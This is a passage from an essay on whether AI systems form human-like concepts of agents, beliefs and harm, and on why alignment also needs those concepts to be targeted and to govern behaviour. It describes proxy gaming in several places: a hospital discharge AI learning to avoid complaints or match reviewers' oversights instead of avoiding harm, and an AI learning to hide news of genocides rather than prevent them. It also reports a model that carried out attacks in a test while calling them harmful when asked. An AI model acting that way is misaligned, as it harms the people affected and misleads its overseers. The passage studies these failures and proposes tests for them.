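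The same heads also did this for things other than beliefs. One set of stories replaced the character with a photograph taken before the object moved. Another task used Python code, in which changing the list `a` leaves `b` out of date after `b = a.copy()` but changes `b` too after `b = a`. The pattern of important heads for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs and at 0.90 with the pattern for code.

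The signals were also partly interchangeable. Adding the "out of date" signal from photographs to the belief stories shifted the answers slightly more than the belief stories' own signal did, and the code signal had about three quarters of the effect of their own. Transfer from the belief stories to photographs and code was weaker. On code, the belief signal had only 36% of the effect of the code signal.

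This suggests that the model solves the task mainly by detecting that a record no longer matches the world, rather than by using a mechanism specific to minds. People appear to have something more specialised, since one region of the human brain responds substantially more to false beliefs than to photographs with the same outdated content. But a belief is a kind of record that can go out of date, so a general mechanism for such records could be a useful part of a concept of belief. Sahin and colleagues also leave open the possibility that the models do some further processing specific to beliefs.

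Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that a cruder influence, the response to a single verb, can push a model towards or away from the right answer. They calculated the average difference in OLMo 2 7B's activity between stories that ended with "thinks" and matching stories that ended with an action. Adding this difference to the model's activity during the action stories improved its answers about false beliefs and worsened those about true ones. Subtracting it improved its answers about true beliefs.

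All these experiments concern beliefs. None tests whether a model represents what a character wants, although understanding what others want is the first of Wellman's steps and is central to the infant experiments with reaching.

### When belief tracking appears in training

Language models learn to track beliefs later than they learn grammar. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that OLMo 2 passed 80% on a standard grammar test after 0.05% of its training text, but needed 12.5%, or 250 times as much, to score above chance on tests of false belief.

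*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) compared OLMo 2 with Pythia, a family of models trained on roughly a tenth as much text. Pythia models of every size stayed at chance, as did the smallest OLMo 2 model. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, towards the end of the main stage of training. A model therefore needed both enough capacity and far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime.

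The 13-billion model generally learned where the wine was at the start and end of the story before it learned where David would look for it. This order makes sense because a false belief can only be recognised by comparing it with the facts. But the model's knowledge of the scene was inconsistent. When David had a false belief, the model tended to attribute one to Marta too, even though she always knows where the wine is because she moved it. It was also poor at naming who had originally put the wine in the garage. Rivière and colleagues suggest that the model may have a collection of overlapping sensitivities instead of a single ability to reason about minds.

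### Can text alone yield the concept of an agent?

A model might learn about minds from text because people write about others in terms of what they want, see and believe, and these descriptions have to fit what the others then do. A model can better predict the next sentence of a story if it keeps track of what each character wants, sees and believes. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) adds that it seems reasonable to expect an understanding of minds in any system that can socialise at a human level.

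Evidence from children gives this some support. Deaf children whose parents can hear see people act all day, but miss much of the talk about thoughts and feelings. Wellman reports that they go through the same steps in understanding minds as other children, but often take until adolescence to get as far as hearing children do in preschool. Talk therefore seems to teach children a great deal about minds. This doesn't show that talk would be enough by itself, since children who hear it can also see, act and want things of their own.

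The opposing view is that language models reproduce the way people talk about agents. They learn to associate "thinks" with an object's original location, or a mislabelled bag with a mistaken character, and these associations produce correct answers as long as the story is typical.

Most of the evidence on *constancy* supports this second view. If a model has a concept of belief, changes to a story should affect its answers about a character's beliefs only when they change what the character knows. But the models' answers often changed when a verb was replaced and stayed the same when a bag was made transparent, which would let the character see inside.

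The results on *extension* give more support to the first view. The same mechanism carries over from a person's belief to a photograph and a line of code, so it cannot be a memory of one kind of story. But it is only a small part of a concept of an agent, because it also applies to photographs and Python lists, which have no goals.

*Use* is the most revealing test, because someone with the concept combines what an agent wants with what it has seen to predict what it will do. The largest OLMo 2 model did this fairly well when the story ended with David going to get the wine. The 13-billion-parameter model's mistake about Marta is evidence against its having the concept, since the same facts that make David wrong make her right. GPT-4o's scores on CoreCognition show a similar gap between abilities that belong together. When shown a picture, it was about as good as people at judging what others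 want, but far worse at judging what they can see.

These models therefore learned more than set phrases from text alone, but not a concept of an agent that stays consistent across a scene. A larger text-only model might do better. If the trend that Trott and colleagues measured continued, a model ten times the size of their best one would do about as well as people on the stories in their study. Even perfect scores from the leading commercial models wouldn't show that text alone is enough, because those models also learn from images, human feedback and the results of their own actions.

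## What alignment needs from a model's concepts

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to decide when patients can go home, and instructs it never to harm them. The instruction works only if three conditions hold:

- *Representation.* The system represents what people mean by harm, including injuries that nobody notices.
- *Pointing.* The instruction, or the system's training, picks out that representation and not a near substitute.
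- *Control.* The representation governs what the system does, even when it also has other goals.

A model can have a concept of harm without that concept guiding its decisions. For example, a system that decides which patients to send home may have learned from medical writing that some patients suffer at home and tell nobody. But if its developers used complaints to measure harm, training may have taught it to send home the patients who are least likely to complain.

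A concept can also point to the right thing without controlling what the system does. Suppose the developers fix the first mistake, and the system now applies the word "harm" correctly whenever a doctor asks about a patient. It could still discharge a patient too early when the ward is full, because its training rewarded freeing beds more strongly than avoiding harm.

The same conditions apply to "agent" and "preference". Most experiments on infants and video models test only representation, so even excellent results would not show whether the other two conditions are met.

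### Why values depend on concepts

Value alignment usually means getting AI systems to act according to human values, although *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers often define it loosely or not at all. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that value alignment depends on concept alignment, which means that a person and an AI system agree on the concepts they use to describe a situation.

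One of their examples is a young child and an adult dividing juice. The child thinks a tall, narrow glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. The two may agree that equal shares are fair but disagree about whether these shares are equal.

Alignment needs a model to share people's concepts, not just their words. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears someone say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean a rabbit, an attached part of a rabbit or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and pointing at more rabbits would not settle which. AI systems have made simpler mistakes of this kind. One image classifier labeled pictures "wolf" when they had snow in the background. A picture of a wolf on grass would expose that error, but some mistaken concepts match the intended one in every case anyone thinks to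 check.

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) shows how a mistake about concepts leads to a mistake about values. The paper uses inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer infers what someone finds rewarding from what they do.

In the example, Alice wants coffee. She prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant and goes to the bakery whenever she thinks she can reach it. In some places the bakery is in a closed courtyard, and the only way in is through an unlocked building. Alice assumes all the buildings are locked, so she goes to the restaurant instead. The observer sees her make three trips. The bakery is easy to reach on the first and enclosed on the other two, so she goes to the bakery once and the restaurant twice.

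The observer can reason backwards from her choices with Bayes' rule, as in the earlier example of an agent choosing between a ball and a cup. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice picks her favourite 90% of the time when she thinks she can reach both places, and always picks the restaurant when she thinks she can reach nothing else:

| Hypothesis about Alice | Probability of her three choices |
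|---|---|
| Prefers the bakery, knows about the unlocked buildings | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Prefers the restaurant, knows about them | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Prefers the bakery, doesn't know | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Prefers the restaurant, doesn't know | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

A standard observer assumes that Alice knows what it knows, so it considers only the top two rows and concludes with 90% probability (0.081 / 0.090) that she prefers the restaurant. An observer that starts with all four rows equally likely concludes with 83% probability (0.909 / 1.09) that she prefers the bakery. More trips of the same kind would make the standard observer surer of the wrong answer.

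The standard observer's map of the city is correct, so a better model of the world would not help. It lacks Alice's map, which it needs to work out what she wants. It also needs the correct map so that it can help her by telling her about the unlocked building.

Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much such a mistake can cost:

loss ≤ γ × R / (1 − γ)² × mismatch

R is the largest possible reward. The mismatch is the largest difference between what really follows an action and what the person expects to follow. γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. The factor γ / (1 − γ)² is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when it is 0.99, so even a small misunderstanding can lead to a large loss when distant consequences matter. This is only an upper limit, and the actual loss may be far smaller.

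In simulations of this situation, the standard observer was confidently wrong, while one that inferred Alice's knowledge and preferences together was right. When 100 people saw the routes, 70% correctly inferred the preference in the difficult case, compared with at least 98% in each of the three easier cases. People can evidently reason this way, but the instructions had warned them that some walkers might not notice the shortcuts.

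The successful observer had similar help, because the researchers supplied the idea that Alice might not know about the unlocked buildings. An observer outside the laboratory would have to think of that possibility and take it seriously. With the invented numbers, an observer that gave it only a 1% chance at the start would end up with an 18% probability that Alice prefers the bakery.

The example supports the claim that values can't be inferred reliably without the right concepts. It doesn't show that concept alignment has to be finished first, since the observer that succeeded worked out the concepts and the values together.

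### Do different learners arrive at the same concepts?

An optimist can argue that a capable model will learn human concepts without anyone teaching them, because the world makes some concepts more useful than others. The alignment researcher John Wentworth set out this idea, called the natural abstraction hypothesis, in *Alignment By Default* (2020).

Wentworth points out that a simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain everything there is to know about its trees, but no simple part of it would correspond to "tree". Neural networks trained to predict often do have such a part, such as a single neuron or a direction in their activity. Wentworth's explanation is that a network can't carry so much detail. The exact position of a molecule in a trunk makes no predictable difference to anything far away, because noise swamps its effects. Knowing that the thing is a tree helps predict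 a great deal, including what other trees are like. Any learner with limited capacity can therefore predict more by representing the tree than by tracking its molecules.

*Natural Latents* (2025) gives the idea a mathematical form. It asks when an agent can be sure that its concepts will translate into those of another agent that makes the same predictions. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world, such as a tree's leaves and its bark, and let Λ be a concept, such as the tree's species. The guarantee holds if, at least approximately,

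- P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ), so that once the species is known, the leaves reveal nothing more about the bark, and
- either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to work out Λ, so that the leaves or the bark would identify the species.

Harm often fails the second requirement. A patient's injury may leave no trace in the hospital's records or in what the patient says. The concept of harm might still translate from one agent to another, but this result doesn't guarantee that it will in the cases that matter most for safety.

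Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, looked for convergence in existing networks. They propose that networks trained on different kinds of data are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. "They're both shadows of the same world," Phillip Isola, the senior author, said of language and vision models in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026). In an idealised case, Huh and colleagues show that a network's measure of similarity depends only on how often two things occur together:

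similarity of a and b = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + constant

A network trained on pictures and one trained on text would then represent red and orange as equally similar, if both kinds of data reflect how often the colours occur together in the world.

The test for convergence used captioned pictures. For each picture, it compared the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly with the ten whose captions a language model represented most similarly to that picture's caption. The score was how many of these ten neighbours the two models shared. More capable language models shared more neighbours with the vision models.

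Later studies narrowed this conclusion. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that some measures make large networks look alike even when they are unrelated. Wider networks get higher scores by chance, and deeper ones offer more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. The team estimated the chance level by shuffling which picture went with which caption. After this correction, the trend largely disappeared from measures that compare the overall arrangement of items, but it remained in measures of shared neighbours.

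In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) found that agreement extends beyond close neighbours. They linked all the items in each model into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then counted the links that two models' trees shared. More capable models shared more links, even after the correction for chance. The trend flattened when the score also required linked items to be about the same distance apart in both models. The models were therefore converging on which items go together, but much less on how similar those items are.

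*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis. It repeats the neighbour test with far more pictures than the 1,024 that Huh and colleagues used. In such a small collection, two models may have the same nearest neighbour only because there is nothing closer. With millions of pictures, a vision model might match a car to another car in the same pose, while a language model matches the car's caption to that of another car of the same make.

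| Models compared | Items to choose from | Share of ten nearest neighbours in common |
|---|---|---|
| Vision and language | 1,024 | 13.5% |
| Vision and language | 15 million | 0.8% |
| Two vision or two language models | 1 million or more | Roughly 35–62% |

Agreement between vision and language models stayed stable when the nearest 1% of the collection counted as neighbours, which comes closer to measuring whether the models share broad categories. The original result probably measured this too, since ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%. More detailed captions increased agreement only up to 100 to 250 words. Recent language models also agreed with vision models less than the original trend predicted from their scores on reasoning and knowledge tests.

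*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models are more alike in how they represent a problem than in how they compute an answer. It also finds greater similarity between untrained models (0.864) than between trained ones (0.612), which suggests that shared design explains part of the similarity. This comparison calls for some caution because network size can inflate the measure it uses.

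There is also evidence that networks and people converge. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) compared many vision networks with human brain scans. The features the networks shared were also the ones that best matched the brain. Fewer than ten of these features were enough to preserve most of a network's similarity to the brain.

Together these studies make it likely that very different learners will form many of the same broad categories. Alignment also depends on finer distinctions. Two models could both classify a surgeon's incision and an attacker's cut as wounds but differ on which one they classify as harm. None of these studies tested the concepts of agent, preference or harm.

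### The pointers problem

Even if a model has the right concept, its developers still have to make that concept the target of its training. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. In *The Pointers Problem*, he argues that people's values concern things they infer and can't observe directly. For example, someone can want other people to actually be happy, including people they will never meet. But that person's choices and ratings can depend only on what they believe.

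Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks which is best. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that rarely appears in the news. The person doesn't notice it in the pictures and ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. The person ranks other worlds low when their pictures show mass graves. The AI may then learn to prevent news of genocides instead of the genocides themselves.

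Showing more pictures would not solve the problem, because nobody could take in everything about a world. Asking people to rate the AI's actions instead would require them to foresee all the consequences. Observing behaviour has limits too, since people never get to act on many of the things they care about. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx uses the term "value generalization problem" for the problem of predicting the rest of someone's values from such a limited sample.

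Some human concepts may also have no counterpart in the world. A person may want ghosts to be happy, and it is unclear what an AI should do about that if there are no ghosts. The AI will make false predictions if it adopts the person's view of the world, but a more accurate view may not include the thing the person cares about. Harm and preference are less extreme cases, but people's ideas of them may also include false assumptions.

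The hospital example shows why training can favour the substitute. Suppose reviewers rate 1,000 of the system's decisions and miss harm to a patient in 20 of them. A system that judged actual harm perfectly would agree with 98% of the ratings, while one that had learned to predict exactly what reviewers notice would agree with all of them and score higher.

*Alignment By Default* describes how training might still teach a model to track actual harm. If the model already has a simple representation of harm from predicting text or video, training can use it straight away, whereas an accurate model of the reviewers' oversights would take more data to learn. The ratings would need to be good enough to pick out harm but too few or too noisy to teach the model those oversights. Wentworth accepts that it may be impossible to meet both conditions.

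In 2020 Wentworth estimated a chance of about 70% that networks trained for prediction would form a simple representation of human values. If they did, he gave a 10 to 20% chance that training would produce an aligned system this way. He later explained that the 70% referred to the things people care about, and that he was less sure about the values themselves. These are one researcher's guesses, but although he was optimistic that networks would share human concepts, he was much less optimistic that training would point a system at them.

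Modern language models make this path both easier and harder. Developers can name the concept they mean and describe cases that separate it from its substitutes. For example, they can write a story in which a patient is injured and nobody ever finds out, then check whether the model classifies this as harm. But a model trained on a great deal of text about people probably already represents what reviewers tend to notice, so it may learn the substitute just as easily as the intended concept.

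### Whether human-like representations help

Some researchers have tried to make models' concepts more human instead of waiting for them to converge. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) starts with a task in which people see three pictures and choose the odd one out. A model can do the same task by finding the two pictures it represents as most similar and choosing the third.

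The team adjusted one vision model to imitate human choices, using 4.7 million answers from about 12,000 people. They used this model to label ten million new sets of three pictures, then trained other vision models to match its labels. These models improved most on sets whose pictures showed very different kinds of things. Before this training, they matched the majority human choice in 36 to 57% of these sets, where guessing would give 33%. Afterwards, they matched it in 66 to 69%. People agreed with one another 62% of the time.

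After the training, one model grouped lizards with other animals. Before it, the model had represented them as similar to some plants and fruits because of their colour, texture or background. Such errors show that networks can agree with one another without agreeing with people. DINOv2, the vision model in most of Koepke and colleagues' comparisons, scored only 57% on the broad distinctions before this training.

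The human-like models were also better at other tasks. When they had one labelled example of each category, their accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. On photographs chosen because models tend to misclassify them, it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. This is good evidence that human-like concepts help a model apply what it has learned to new cases. However, the concepts were categories of objects, and the judgements took no account of context. Whether something is harmful often depends on context, such as whether a patient agreed to an operation.

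*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023) tests values more directly. Its agents learned which options people would rate highly on morality and several other values, and applied what they learned about one option to others they represented as similar. Agents whose similarity measures were closer to people's generally learned faster, made fewer harmful choices while learning and did better on new options. But human-like similarity did not clearly help agents predict how difficult new tasks were, and when the reward depended on length, a measure based on length worked better.

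These results support part of the argument for concept alignment, because human-like representations made human ratings easier to learn. They don't solve the pointers problem, since the agents were still learning ratings. An agent that generalizes from ratings as people do could also generalize the raters' mistakes. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that copying human judgement perfectly may be undesirable because human judgement contains flaws and contradictions, and that concepts may differ between people and cultures.

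### What infant-like development would add

If a model learned a concept in the same order as infants and made the same mistakes along the way, that could help researchers predict how it would treat untested cases. Shared mistakes are better evidence than matching scores that the model and the child use the same rule, which would make them more likely to agree on new cases.

A model doesn't have to learn concepts in the same order as infants, however. Children in China and the United States learn about other people's beliefs and ignorance in different orders, but both groups come to understand the two concepts. A model could likewise start with language and later learn what a reach for a toy looks like.

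Learning concepts in the same stages as infants isn't sufficient either. Two quite different learners could pass through the same stages because of patterns in their data, then diverge on concepts that infants don't have yet, such as informed consent. Alignment depends heavily on these later concepts, and early similarity to infants provides little evidence about them.

Infant studies are more useful for designing tests. The 14-month-olds who gave crackers to someone who preferred broccoli seemed willing to help, but they didn't act on her preference. An AI assistant could fail in the same way and still look helpful to everyone who shares the preferences it assumes. Testers could check for this with users who clearly state unusual preferences.

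### Understanding preferences and caring about them

The opposite failure is to understand what someone wants and not care. A con artist and a good nurse need much the same knowledge of a person's hopes and fears. A model that learns to predict how both behave will therefore represent people's preferences well, but nothing in the prediction task makes it favour the nurse's use of that knowledge.

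Some researchers conclude that prediction will never produce concern for others, because human concern rests on innate drives. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience, holds a version of this view. He argues that much of the human brain learns a model of the world from scratch, while the hypothalamus and brainstem supply drives that shape what a person comes to want. On this account, a child feels bad when a friend cries because the child has such drives as well as an accurate idea of the friend's sadness. A self-supervised model may acquire the idea, but it lacks the drives.

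One reply is that human feedback could serve the same purpose as innate drives. The drives have a pointing problem too, since genes can't contain a description of a particular friend's happiness. They presumably rely on simple signals, such as a smile or a cry, which become connected to concepts the child learns. If signals this crude can produce concern for others in people, imperfect human feedback might do the same in a model that already represents what people want. *Alignment By Default* describes a similar process, in which training uses a representation the model has already learned through prediction.

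This reply shows that innate drives may not be necessary, but it gives little reason to think current training can adequately replace them. Evolution had a very long time to adjust human drives, yet they still leave many people indifferent to the suffering of strangers. Feedback can also reward a model for only appearing to care. Proponents of innate drives are therefore right that prediction alone is not enough, but experiments are needed to determine how well feedback can supply what is missing.

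Such experiments have to test control, and asking a model about its values is a poor way to do so, because a correct answer is weak evidence about what the model will do in the middle of a task. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a model had carried out attacks in a test but often called such an attack harmful when asked about it separately.

*Toward Stable Value Alignment* (2026) suggests that control can fail because strong signals about the task may distort information about values as it passes through a language model's layers. To address this, the paper proposes a separate module that guides the model's output.

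A model may also use one representation when it answers questions about harm and another when it chooses actions. Video models are a partial parallel, since the features that encode an object's direction overlap little with those that distinguish possible from impossible events. A probe that found "harm" while a model answered questions might therefore miss whatever guides its actions.

A better test of control would vary only whether an action is harmful and see whether the model's choice changes. In the hospital example, testers could give the system two patients whose records and pressure on beds are identical, except that one patient's notes mention that there is nobody at home to help. If the system recognises the danger when asked but discharges both patients, its concept of harm isn't governing the decision. The testers could then strengthen the internal representation of harm and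 run the case again. If the system now kept the patient without help in hospital and still sent the other home, that would be evidence that the representation can affect its decisions but was too weak in the original case.
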